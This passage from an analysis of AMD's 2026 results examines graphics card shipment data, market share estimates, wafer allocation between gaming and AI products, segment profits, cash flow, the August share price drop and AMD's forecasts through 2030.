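Graphics card sales rose across the industry in the spring of 2026, which suggests that high prices were not driving gamers away. Peddie estimates that card makers shipped 12.5 million desktop graphics cards in the second quarter, 6.6% more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* reports first-half shipments of 24.3 million, up from 20.8 million. Shipments of notebook graphics chips also rose, and total shipments of separate graphics processors for desktops and notebooks increased 14.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices*.

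Peddie thinks people hurried to buy before cards became even more expensive. He found that sales of high-end cards had jumped as prices rose, and he named the war in Iran as another reason buyers expected higher prices. A jump at the high end would have helped Nvidia more than AMD, whose RX 9000 series has no rival to the RTX 5090.

Some of the cards may not have gone into gaming PCs. In the second quarter of 2025 the industry shipped about 53 graphics cards for every 100 desktop processors, and a year later it shipped 89. Olšan suggests that many cards went into older PCs as upgrades, or into workstations and servers that run AI. The AI boom may therefore have increased card sales both by leading worried gamers to buy early and by adding buyers who weren't gamers.

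The third quarter seems to fit the price explanation much better. Card shipments usually rise from the second quarter to the third, but this time they fell 9.9% to 11.2 million, 6.6% lower than a year earlier. Shipments of all PC graphics processors, including those built into CPUs, fell 5.0% in a year, according to *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026). Peddie blames AI demand for absorbing the supply of memory and pushing prices beyond what many buyers would pay. He also says earlier panic buying had used up some of the demand.

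In the first nine months of 2026, the industry still shipped about 8% more cards than in the same months of 2025. But Peddie forecasts that shipments will fall from 44.8 million cards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028.

This evidence makes Su's account of the second quarter less convincing. Prices had risen and Radeon revenue had fallen, but buyers overall were still buying cards. The strong comparison quarter probably explains more of the Radeon decline than she suggested.

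### Market share figures that contradict AMD's

Jon Peddie Research also estimates each company's share of the card market, which gives a rough count of AMD's cards. The 2025 shares come from HotHardware and from TweakTown's *NVIDIA and GeForce RTX has 94% of the discrete GPU market*. The card total for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Silva's *Jon Peddie Research report highlights sluggish Q1 for PC market* (2026). Olšan calculated AMD's shares for early 2026 from the rounded figures.

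| Quarter | All graphics cards (million) | AMD's share | AMD's cards (million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q2 2025 | 11.6 | 6% | 0.70 |
| Q3 2025 | about 12.0 | 7% | 0.84 |
| Q1 2026 | 11.8 | about 8.5% | 1.00 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | about 8.4% | 1.05 |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 | about 9% | 1.01 |

By this count, AMD's card shipments rose by about 50% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. But AMD says its gaming graphics revenue fell over the same period, even though card prices were rising. The two claims are unlikely to both be right if they cover the same sales.

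Timing may explain part of the gap, since a card maker may ship a finished card months after buying the kit from AMD. If card makers stocked up on kits in the first quarter, they could have shipped more cards in the second while buying less from AMD.

The estimate for 2025 is also doubtful. Peddie (2025) reported that total card shipments grew 22.2% in a year, and HotHardware gives Nvidia's share in the second quarter of 2024 as 88%, which leaves about 12% for AMD. AMD's shipments would then have fallen 39%, from about 1.14 million cards to 0.70 million. But AMD reported higher Radeon revenue that quarter and could not meet demand. Its average price would have had to rise by more than 60% to offset that drop. More likely, the 6% share was too low, which makes the later growth look larger than it was. Olšan notes that the firm sometimes revises its figures.

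The industry totals are more reliable than the figures for AMD's share, because Nvidia accounts for about nine-tenths of the totals and an error in AMD's small share barely changes them. The totals are good evidence about demand for cards in general, but AMD's own statement that revenue fell is a better guide to Radeon.

### Nvidia no longer reports gaming revenue

Nvidia doesn't make chips for the PlayStation or Xbox, so its gaming revenue would be a useful test of demand for graphics cards, separate from demand for aging consoles. That revenue was nearly $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025, a record and 49% more than a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Posts Monster Earnings Again On Red Hot Blackwell Demand*.

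There is no matching figure for 2026 because Nvidia now includes gaming in a category called Edge Computing, along with products for cars and robots. On its August call, the company instead gave more detail about data centers, such as $49 billion of revenue from the largest cloud companies (NVIDIA, 2026).

Nvidia's totals don't show whether its gaming revenue rose or fell. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, reports revenue of $96.2 billion, including $89.0 billion from data centers, which leaves $7.2 billion for everything else. If gaming revenue had fallen 31%, as AMD's did, it would have been about $3.0 billion, with $4.2 billion from other products. If it had grown 10%, it would have been $4.7 billion, with $2.5 billion from other products.

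TweakTown guesses that Nvidia's gaming revenue fell, basing this partly on the fall in AMD's. That is weak evidence because AMD's decline came mainly from consoles. Applying Nvidia's estimated shares of 94% and 90% to the card totals gives about 10.9 million cards in the second quarter of 2025 and 11.3 million a year later. Since prices also rose, Nvidia's revenue from gaming cards more likely rose than fell. It could still have fallen if many of the cards went to AI workstations and Nvidia counts those sales elsewhere.

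### Did AMD move wafers or engineers from gaming to AI?

A more direct accusation is that AMD took manufacturing capacity away from gaming, which it had a strong incentive to do. The graphics processor in an RX 9070 XT uses about as much silicon as five eight-core chiplets in a standard Turin server processor. AMD sells server processors with about 40 cores for thousands of dollars, while the whole RX 9070 XT card launched at $599.

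Capacity on one manufacturing process can't simply replace capacity on another, so the accusation is plausible only where gaming and data center products use the same process. TSMC makes AMD's main products on these processes:

| TSMC process | Gaming products | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| 6-nanometer | Later versions of the PlayStation 5 chip | Input/output dies in EPYC and desktop Ryzen processors, base dies in the MI350 series |
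| 4-nanometer | Radeon RX 9000 series | Compute dies in standard Turin and desktop Ryzen 9000 processors |
| 3-nanometer | None of the current consoles or Radeon cards | Compute dies in high-density Turin processors and the MI350 series |
| 2-nanometer | None of the current consoles or Radeon cards | Compute dies in Venice |

AMD could therefore have used some Radeon wafers for standard Turin processors, but not for the compute dies of its accelerators or high-density server processors. The input/output and base dies, which handle connections within those products, do share a process with the PlayStation 5 chip. Gaming and data center chips could also compete for substrates and packaging plants, though the most advanced packaging is mainly for accelerators.

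AMD has said it is adding capacity to meet server demand. In their prepared remarks in May and August, neither Su nor Hu said that AMD had taken capacity from gaming. Leaving it out isn't a denial, but the sales figures also make a large transfer unlikely. AMD greatly increased its shipments of PC processors, many of which are made on the same 4-nanometer process as Radeon. Console chip sales also rose from the first quarter to the second, when server supply was tight. Neither increase would have been likely if AMD had moved many wafers away from consumer chips.

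AMD could still have favored Ryzen over Radeon within its consumer business. Peddie wrote in November that the supply of graphics processors had tightened in the third quarter, although he didn't say which companies' supply had tightened or why. AMD doesn't disclose how it divided its wafers or whether card makers ordered more Radeon kits than it delivered, and outsiders would need to know both to settle the question.

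A shift of engineers to AI is a less likely cause of this quarter's fall, because a new chip takes years to design. The current consoles date from 2020 and the RX 9000 series from 2025, so moving engineers to AI in 2025 or 2026 could not have reduced sales of these products much. The effect would come later, as delayed or missing products. Peddie listed a lack of new products among the reasons for weak card sales in the third quarter of 2026, but he didn't attribute that lack to AI.

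AMD's statements about its spending give mixed evidence. Hu attributed higher operating costs to research on AI chips, systems and software, but she also said AMD was spending more on products for its Client and Gaming segment. Most of that money could have gone to PC processors. The number of engineers working on Radeon and console chips each year would be much better evidence, but AMD doesn't publish it.

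### A rough estimate of AI's share

Many ways of dividing the $343 million decline fit AMD's statements. The table shows three, in millions of dollars. The amounts and percentages are assumptions chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Case | Console decline | Part due to memory costs | Graphics decline | Part due to memory costs | Total due to memory costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
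| Low | 300 | 0% | 43 | 50% | 22 (6%) |
| Middle | 250 | 20% | 93 | 50% | 97 (28%) |
| High | 172 | 50% | 171 | 100% | 257 (75%) |

The high case relies on the strongest possible reading of "primarily" and leaves out Radeon's strong comparison quarter. It also assumes that high memory prices caused half of the console decline, although console chip sales were already falling in line with Su's February forecast. A result between the low and middle cases fits the evidence better, so AI demand probably caused between 5% and 30% of the fall.

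These cases assume that AI was responsible for the whole increase in memory costs. They also leave out any cards that people bought early because they expected higher prices. Those purchases moved Radeon sales from later quarters into the first half of 2026, so second-quarter results probably understate what the memory shortage cost AMD over the year.

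## What the shift did to profit, cash and the share price

AMD's profit shifted toward data centers faster than its revenue did. The table shows operating profit in millions of dollars, from AMD's August release. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of making, developing and selling products, before interest and tax.

| Segment | Q2 2025 | % of revenue | Q2 2026 | % of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
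| Data Center | −155 | −5% | 2,103 | 31% |
| Client and Gaming | 767 | 21% | 582 | 15% |
| Embedded | 275 | 33% | 386 | 40% |
| Costs outside the segments | −1,021 | | −1,081 | |
| Total | −134 | −2% | 1,990 | 17% |

The costs outside the segments are mainly stock-based pay and the gradual write-off of technology and customer relationships that AMD gained by buying other companies. The Embedded segment earned two-thirds as much as the Client and Gaming segment on a quarter of the revenue.

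Client and Gaming's revenue rose by $220 million from a year earlier, but its costs rose by $405 million, so it earned $185 million less. In its quarterly filing, AMD attributed the lower profit mainly to higher operating expenses, meaning spending on research, marketing and administration. On the August call, Hu cited spending on sales and marketing as well as product development.

That explanation is plausible, but the loss of gaming revenue probably hurt too. AMD doesn't publish separate profits for Client and gaming, so any estimate needs assumptions. If AMD kept 40% of the extra $563 million in Client revenue after manufacturing costs, it gained $225 million. If it would have kept 30% of the $343 million in lost gaming revenue, that loss reduced profit by $103 million. The segment's operating expenses would then need to have risen by about $307 million to produce the reported fall in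 profit. That is about a third of the increase for the whole company, which seems reasonable. With the same expenses but steady gaming sales, the segment's profit would have fallen by only about $80 million.

The second quarter of 2025 was also unusually profitable for Client and Gaming. The segment's operating margin fell only from 17% to 16% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with a fall from 21% to 15% between the second quarters.

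### Removing the MI308 charge

Data Center's loss in 2025 came from a charge of about $800 million that AMD took on the MI308 because of the export controls. Without the charge, Data Center would have earned about $645 million, or 20% of its revenue. Its profit roughly tripled from that adjusted figure in a year.

On this basis, Client and Gaming was still AMD's most profitable segment in the second quarter of 2025, earning 45% of the three segments' combined profit. A year later it earned 19%, and Data Center earned 68%.

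AMD's adjusted results usually make quarters easier to compare, but they did not leave out this charge. Adjusted earnings per share rose from $0.48 to $1.66, or 246%. On the call, Hu put the increase at about 82% on a comparable basis. The figures in the release give the same answer, using the 13% tax rate that AMD applies to its adjusted results:

1. After tax, the charge cost 800 × 0.87 = $696 million.
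2. Divided among 1,630 million shares, that is $0.43 a share.
3. Comparable earnings in 2025 were 0.48 + 0.43 = $0.91 a share.
4. Growth was 1.66 ÷ 0.91 − 1 = 82%.

Net income under standard accounting rules rose 163%, but one-time items distorted both quarters. In 2025, an $853 million tax benefit roughly offset the MI308 charge. In 2026, AMD recorded $483 million in gains on long-term investments, mostly because companies it owned shares in had gone public. AMD cannot yet sell most of those shares, and some restrictions last until October 2028.

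The 82% increase is the best measure of how profit changed, and it is well above the 50% growth in revenue. Excluding the charge, AMD's adjusted operating margin rose from 22% to 27%. About half of that gain in margin came from a higher gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. The other half came from operating expenses growing more slowly than revenue, at 40%.

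### Why more accelerator sales can lower the margin

AMD's adjusted gross margin rose from 43% to 56%, but about 10 of those 13 points were due to the MI308 charge. Hu put the rest at more than two points and attributed it to a better product mix and a larger contribution from the data center.

AMD does not publish gross margins by product. Hu told analysts that server CPUs raise the company's average and that data center AI margins are "slightly below corporate average". Rapid growth in accelerator sales can therefore increase profit while reducing the company's overall margin.

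A company with $10 billion in revenue and a 56% gross margin has $5.6 billion in gross profit. If it adds $3 billion of accelerator sales at a 52% margin, gross profit rises to $7.16 billion, but the overall margin falls to 55.1%. If half of the new sales are instead server CPUs with a 60% margin, gross profit reaches $7.28 billion and the overall margin stays at 56%. The 52% and 60% margins are illustrative, but they show why Hu said the 2027 margin would depend on how quickly each business grew.

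Accelerators grew faster than AMD's other products in the second quarter but did not lower its gross margin. Estimates in Sharma's *AMD postQ* (2026) imply that data center GPUs rose from about 12% of AMD's revenue to 24%. Server CPUs also made up a larger share of revenue. Client and Gaming fell from 47% of revenue to 33%, so its chips probably have lower gross margins on average than AMD's data center products. If so, the decline in console chips reduced AMD's profit but raised its gross margin.

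The margin could come under more pressure when AMD ships Helios in volume. Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out on the call that Helios has almost 50% more HBM than the competition, and asked whether this exposed AMD to higher memory prices. Su replied that AMD had good visibility into its HBM supply for 2027 and could offer less memory to customers whose models did not need it. Her reply addressed supply more than cost. She also expected yields, the proportion of products that work, to improve over the first few quarters. Until then, each working unit will cost more to make.

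### Where the cash went

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its spending on property and equipment. AMD's fell from $2,566 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $1,558 million in the second, even though profit rose. The table breaks down the change in millions of dollars. A minus sign in the two quarterly columns means an item used cash.

| Item | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Difference |
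|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Net income without non-cash items | 2,499 | 3,096 | +597 |
| Customer receivables | +280 | −1,246 | −1,526 |
| Inventory | −125 | −423 | −298 |
| Prepayments and other assets | −308 | −683 | −375 |
| Payables to suppliers | −104 | +2,274 | +2,378 |
| Other liabilities | +713 | −652 | −1,365 |
| **Cash from operations** | **2,955** | **2,366** | **−589** |
| Capital spending | −389 | −808 | −419 |
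| **Free cash flow** | **2,566** | **1,558** | **−1,008** |

Receivables are bills that customers have not yet paid. AMD records revenue from most products when it ships them, but customers pay later, so fast growth ties up cash. A fall in receivables brought in $280 million in the first quarter, according to AMD's filing. In the second quarter, receivables rose by $1,246 million, or about 21%, while revenue grew 13%, so higher sales explain only part of the increase. AMD may also have shipped more products late in the quarter, or customers may have taken longer to pay.

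Inventory rose to about $8.5 billion, which Hu said was to support data center demand. The increase doesn't seem to come from unsold goods, since work in process (mostly unfinished chips) grew by $497 million between December and June, while finished goods grew by only $14 million. StockStory's *AMD’s (NASDAQ:AMD) Q2 Sales Top Estimates But Stock Drops* (2026) also puts AMD's inventory at 152 days of sales, down from 160 in the previous quarter. AMD used more cash to pay suppliers in advance under supply agreements, which makes sense when manufacturing capacity is scarce.

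Payables, the bills AMD has yet to pay, rose by $2,274 million, which AMD attributes mainly to the timing of its payments. Had they stayed flat, operations would have brought in only $92 million, and free cash flow would have been about −$716 million. A growing company normally owes its suppliers more, so some of this benefit should last, but AMD will have to pay the bills that were outstanding in June. I think this makes the quarter's cash flow weaker than it appears from the headline figure. Other liabilities matter less, because their large movements in the two quarters almost canceled out.

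Capital spending more than doubled from the previous quarter and was nearly three times the $282 million of a year earlier. AMD doesn't own the factories that make its chips, so the increase needs another explanation. Neither Su nor Hu gave one on the call, but the quarterly filing gives some clues. AMD's construction in progress more than doubled in six months, to $1.1 billion. It had also signed $4.5 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet started. After the quarter ended, it signed another $9.5 billion of data center leases, with terms of up to 16 years. AMD would need servers and other equipment to use those buildings, so capital spending will probably stay high.

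AMD could afford the increase. It had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments and $3.2 billion of debt, and free cash flow was still 32% higher than a year earlier. But it bought back no shares in the quarter, after spending $478 million on buybacks in the same quarter of 2025.

### Why the shares fell after good results

AMD's shares rose 7% to $518.58 on August 4, before the company published its results, then fell 8.8% in after-hours trading, according to Benzinga. They were down about 5% the next morning. Later that day, *AMD falls as investors demand bigger AI payoff* (Singh and Agarwal, 2026) reported a price of $482.53, 7% below the previous close. The drop took about $59 billion off AMD's market value. *Stock Market Today* (Schwab Network, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones index set a record the same day, so the wider market does not explain the drop.

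Analysts mostly pointed to high expectations to explain the fall in AMD's share price. AMD's revenue and adjusted earnings were each only 2% to 3% above the average forecast. Sebastien Naji of William Blair thought this "limited upside" would not satisfy investors, according to Pedone's *3 reasons AMD's stock is falling in the face of its latest*. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein suspected that Intel's strong results in July had raised hopes for AMD. TD Cowen's analysts called the results and forecast "objectively good" but said AMD had faced a "very high bar".

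This explanation fits the figures well. The shares had more than doubled since January, and 中财网's *AMD二季报超预期股价却跌5% 资本支出大增是主因* (2026) put their price at nearly 60 times earnings. Investors who pay that much are already counting on rapid growth. The shares had closed at about $485 on August 3, so the drop mostly reversed a one-day rise. AMD's third-quarter forecast also beat the average estimate, but some analysts had hoped for more than $14 billion in revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD more than doubles its data center revenue, but its stock falls* (2026).

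Harlan Sur of J.P. Morgan noted that the gross margin forecast of 56% was slightly below what large investors had expected. On forecast revenue of $13 billion, one percentage point of margin is worth about 7 cents a share after tax, or 3.5% of the $1.93 in earnings per share that analysts forecast for the quarter once they had seen the results. Sur described the gap as modest, so margin was probably a minor reason for the fall in the share price. He considered AMD's growth forecasts for 2027 more important.

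Sharma attributes the drop to capital spending, as do the headlines of SiliconANGLE and 中财网. AMD spent $808 million, while analysts had expected $309 million. Yet free cash flow missed the average forecast by only about $85 million, or 5.2%. Cash from operations must therefore have been about $400 million higher than expected, and the rise in unpaid supplier bills was more than enough to account for that.

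An extra $499 million of spending cannot by itself justify a $59 billion loss in market value, but it could matter as a sign of much higher spending to come. Analysts seem to have taken it that way. By mid-August they had more than doubled their estimates of third-quarter capital spending and cut their free cash flow estimates by 47%. But they also raised their estimates of earnings per share, so they expected AMD to have less cash left over for a while even as it earned more.

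The remaining explanation for the drop is unrelated to AMD's results. Elon Musk said the same evening that SpaceX would build its future AI computing systems only with Nvidia's chips. *Why AMD Stock Dropped Today* (Tenebruso, 2026) calls SpaceX a key AMD customer, and Vested Finance's *How Elon Musk tanked AMD's stock in one sentence* blames the whole drop on Musk. SpaceX was not among the customers for AMD's large announced contracts, so AMD lost possible future sales rather than an announced order. Still, Nvidia's shares rose 3.3% in early trading while AMD's fell, which suggests that the statement had some effect.

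The results and Musk's statement came too close together for anyone to separate their effects on the price. High expectations seem the most likely main cause of the drop, because they explain why small disappointments over margin, spending and one customer could matter so much. By October 2, AMD's shares had recovered to $633.91, according to Google Finance, 22% above their close just before the August results.

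## AMD's August forecasts and what the next quarter showed

AMD made the forecasts in the table on its August call and published its third-quarter results on November 3, 2026. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) contains most of the results, and *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) covers what Su told analysts about servers and Helios.

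| Item | August forecast | Third-quarter result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12.7 billion to $13.3 billion | $13,377 million |
| Data Center, sequential | Strong double-digit growth | +27%, to $8,546 million |
| Embedded, sequential | Strong double-digit growth | +14%, to $1,109 million |
| Client, sequential | Slight growth | −4%, to $2,949 million |
| Gaming, sequential | Strong double-digit decline | −1%, to $773 million |
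| Adjusted gross margin | About 56% | 56% |
| Server revenue, year over year | More than 80% growth in the second half | More than doubled |
| Helios | First shipments late in the quarter | First racks running at five customers |

Revenue was $77 million above the top of AMD's forecast range, and Data Center probably supplied most of the excess. Client and Gaming revenue together fell 3%, close to the "modest decline" AMD had forecast, because better-than-expected Gaming revenue offset worse-than-expected Client revenue.

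AMD's August forecasts for third-quarter revenue, margin, expenses, tax and share count imply adjusted earnings of about $1.93 a share. AMD actually earned $2.09, up 74% from a year earlier. Data Center's operating profit rose to $2,882 million, which was 74% of the three segments' combined profit, up from 68% in the second quarter. Client and Gaming's operating profit fell to $573 million from $867 million a year earlier.

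Under standard accounting rules, operating profit rose 42% from the second quarter, but net income rose only 6%. The share warrants for customers had begun to affect the accounts, and the value of AMD's liabilities under them changed by $1,097 million. The change involved no cash, and AMD excludes it from its adjusted results.

### Servers grew faster than AMD expected

Su said sales of server processors to cloud companies and to enterprises had both more than doubled from a year earlier. AMD forecast growth of more than 80% for the whole second half, which is easy to meet after the third quarter. If server revenue had been equal in the last two quarters of 2025, growth of 60% in the fourth quarter of 2026 would be enough. The actual requirement is slightly higher because server revenue rose between those quarters.

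AI agents seem to have mattered more in the third quarter than in the second. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), Su said agents had contributed significantly to server growth and that cloud companies had added many EPYC processors to run them. AMD still doesn't publish the share of server revenue that comes from agents. Venice began bringing in revenue during the quarter, but cloud companies were still installing many Turin processors.

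### Why gaming revenue barely fell

Gaming revenue fell by only $6 million, from $779 million to $773 million. A "strong double-digit decline" would have meant a fall of at least 10%, to $701 million or less. A 20% fall would have left $623 million.

Headlines reported that third-quarter gaming revenue fell 40% from a year earlier, compared with a 31% fall in the second quarter. The fall was larger only because the 2025 figure was higher. Gaming revenue had risen from $1,122 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $1,298 million in the third. Revenue of $773 million in the third quarter of 2026 was also 31% below the $1,122 million from the second quarter of 2025.

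Flat revenue was better than AMD had forecast, but it was still a poor result for the summer, when console makers usually buy more chips for the holidays.

凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) reports that AMD attributed the 40% fall mainly to lower semi-custom and graphics revenue. In its August release, AMD had named only semi-custom. On the November call, Su said AMD expected the decline in console chips at this stage of the console cycle. Graphics revenue also fell from a year earlier, although shops sold more Radeon cards than in the second quarter.

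Those shop sales may have helped gaming revenue hold up. Card prices were rising quickly by late summer, and some people probably bought early to avoid the next increase. Radeon AI PRO workstation cards, which developers use to run AI models on their own computers, may also have helped. Su said revenue from these cards had grown significantly from the second quarter. She discussed them separately from gaming, but AMD includes Radeon PRO cards in its Gaming business. If it also includes the AI PRO line, demand for AI contributed to AMD's reported gaming revenue.

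TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) attributes the 40% fall to AI demand for memory and other components. It quotes Su saying that higher component prices had caused "a bit of a slowdown" in sales to consumers. But Kovar makes clear that Su was answering a question about PC processors, so her remark is better evidence about Client, whose revenue fell by $113 million from the second quarter although AMD had expected slight growth.

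Su said sales of finished PCs had slowed late in the quarter as memory and other components became more expensive. AMD kept its shipments in line with those sales so that unsold chips would not pile up at PC makers and distributors. Client revenue still rose 7% from a year earlier, thanks to notebook processors, but it had grown 23% in the second quarter. Expensive memory therefore seems to have hurt AMD's PC business more than AMD expected in August.

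### What gaming would need to do in the fourth quarter

Hu had made another gaming forecast in May, when she said that revenue in the second half of 2026 would be more than 20% below the first half. Only the fourth quarter is missing from that comparison:

1. First-half gaming revenue was 720 + 779 = $1,499 million.
2. A 20% fall from that is 1,499 × 0.80 = about $1,199 million.
3. After the third quarter, that leaves 1,199 − 773 = $426 million for the fourth.

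Gaming revenue would have to fall by more than 45% in one quarter for the May forecast to come true. It fell by 35% between the same two quarters of 2025. If it fell by 35% again, it would be about $502 million for the quarter, and second-half gaming revenue would be 15% lower than in the first half.

The forecast could still prove right. Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time* describes Client and Gaming as facing double-digit declines going into 2027. If the segment's revenue fell 10% from the third quarter, it would drop by $372 million. Gaming would have to account for $347 million of that drop to fall to $426 million. That would leave Client almost flat, which seems unlikely when PC sales are slowing. If the segment fell further, gaming could fall to $426 million while Client also declined more.

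I suspect that gaming revenue will exceed $426 million and that Hu's May forecast was too pessimistic. That would hardly be a recovery, since even $502 million would be less than AMD's gaming revenue in any quarter of 2025.

### Is Data Center growth accelerating?

Hu said in August that Data Center growth was continuing to accelerate, and Su said in November that it would accelerate again in the fourth quarter. But year-over-year growth, which is not the measure AMD's executives were using, slowed from 107% in the second quarter to 97% in the third.

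| Quarter of 2026 | Data Center revenue ($ million) | Year over year | Sequential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 5,775 | +57% | Below 16% |
| Second | 6,718 | +107% | +16% |
| Third | 8,546 | +97% | +27% |
| Fourth, implied by AMD's forecast | about 12,170 | at least +111% | +42% |

Su claimed that sequential growth had sped up in every quarter of the year, and the "below 16%" in the table is inferred from that statement. Data Center revenue grew by $943 million in the second quarter and $1,828 million in the third.

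Export controls had depressed revenue in the second quarter of 2025, which inflated the 107% growth a year later. The third quarter's 97% growth is faster than the 81% for the whole first half.

The 97% was also inflated by a low base. AMD (2025) reported that its third-quarter 2025 results included no revenue from MI308 shipments to China. But Data Center revenue had already recovered to about $4.3 billion that quarter, from $3.2 billion in the second, so the low base inflated the 97% much less than the 107%. The 107% was the misleading figure, and growth did accelerate.

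The last row assumes that AMD's total revenue matches its forecast of $17 billion and that its other businesses bring in the same amount as in the third quarter. It also assumes that Data Center revenue did not fall between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026. Even at the bottom of AMD's forecast range, growth from the previous quarter would be about 36%.

### The forecasts for the fourth quarter and 2027

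AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, which would be 66% more than a year earlier. As Tom's Hardware points out, AMD would then have higher quarterly revenue than Intel for the first time.

AMD also forecasts a slightly lower adjusted gross margin of 55%, which fits the growing share of lower-margin accelerators in its sales. Profit should still rise quickly. If adjusted operating expenses are $3.75 billion, as AMD forecasts, operating profit would be about $5.6 billion, or 33% of revenue, up from 29% in the third quarter.

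In August, Tom O'Malley of Barclays asked when AMD's accelerator revenue would overtake its server processor revenue. Su replied that both would grow a lot but didn't give a date. In November, AMD said accelerator revenue would move ahead in the fourth quarter.

The forecasts for 2027 also rose within three months. In August, Su expected server revenue to grow by more than 70% and Data Center revenue to more than double. By November she expected server revenue to double and the company's total revenue to grow by more than 80%. Hu said Data Center would provide more than 80% of the total. At its analyst day a year earlier, AMD (2025) had set a long-term target of increasing revenue by more than 35% a year.

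These forecasts leave little room for growth outside Data Center. If AMD meets its fourth-quarter forecast, revenue for 2026 will be about $52 billion, and 80% growth would take it to about $94 billion. If 80% of that came from Data Center, the other businesses would bring in $19 billion, about the same as in 2026. Embedded is growing, so Client and Gaming would probably shrink.

Su said AMD was planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. She expected AMD to do better than the market by selling more processors for business PCs, and AMD plans to concentrate on expensive models in the consumer market. TechSpot reports that Intel doesn't expect the memory shortage to improve in 2027 either.

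### What could keep AMD from doubling Data Center revenue

An analyst asked on the November call whether AMD's customers would have the financing and land for roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD equipment in 2027. At AMD's minimum estimate of $10 billion a gigawatt, that equipment is worth at least $30 billion, about a third of the revenue AMD's forecast implies for that year.

If a late power connection or building pushed one of the three gigawatts into 2028, AMD would lose at least $10 billion of 2027 revenue, and its growth would fall from 80% to about 61%. That would still be very fast, but far below what AMD has told investors to expect.

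Su answered that AMD had planned the expansion with its customers and knew which data centers the GPUs would go to. She said AMD had good visibility into land and power for 2027. This is reassuring about construction, but she doesn't mention financing in the reply that Kovar quotes. If investors became less enthusiastic about AI, OpenAI's orders could be delayed even if the buildings were ready.

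东方财富网 reports that demand exceeds supply and that wafers, substrates, HBM and advanced packaging limit AMD's growth. Su said AMD had secured more supply since August, which is one reason it raised the 2027 forecast. AMD's inventory grew from $8.5 billion to $11.5 billion during the third quarter, mostly in preparation for data center sales. If HBM becomes more expensive, AMD may earn less on its planned shipments even if it makes all of them.

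AMD's dependence on a few customers is another risk. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were the first to run Helios racks, but some large customers are also developing their own accelerators. OpenAI has chosen Turin as the main CPU for its first custom accelerator platforms, so AMD will earn some revenue from those platforms, but the accelerators could replace Instinct GPUs that OpenAI might otherwise buy. AMD has agreed to acquire Taalas, which designs specialized inference chips, and this should help it compete with customers' own accelerators.

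### The market forecasts for 2030

Su predicted in August that the market for data center accelerators would grow by more than 45% a year to about $1.4 trillion in 2030. She expected the server CPU market to grow by more than 50% a year to about $220 billion. Both forecasts cover sales by all suppliers, not just AMD.

Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, an annual rate of $356 billion. The accelerator forecast is about four times that. AMD and Intel together sold about $9.2 billion of server processors in the second quarter, an annual rate of $37 billion, and the CPU forecast is about six times that. The current CPU market is somewhat larger than their combined sales because it also includes Arm processors.

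There are good reasons to be skeptical of such numbers, since AMD benefits if customers, suppliers and investors believe in a huge market, and its estimates have changed quickly. In November 2025 it presented a strategy for a "$1 trillion compute market". Nine months later, Su said that the market for high-performance and AI computing would approach $2 trillion by 2030. The two figures may not cover the same products, but a forecast that changes this quickly could also fall.

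The assumption about power may be the hardest to defend. If accelerators cost $20 billion a gigawatt, a figure used only for illustration, sales of $1.4 trillion would mean installing 70 gigawatts of equipment in one year. More expensive chips would reduce the number of gigawatts, and some new accelerators would replace old ones in data centers that already have power. Even so, the industry would need to build data centers and power plants far faster than it does now, and customers would have to earn enough from AI to pay for them.

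AMD could grow a great deal even if the forecast is much too high. If the accelerator market reached half the predicted size, each percentage point of market share would still be worth $7 billion a year. AMD's non-CPU data center revenue, most of it from accelerators, was about $2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $11 billion at an annual rate. AMD would need less than 2% of the smaller market to match that annual rate.
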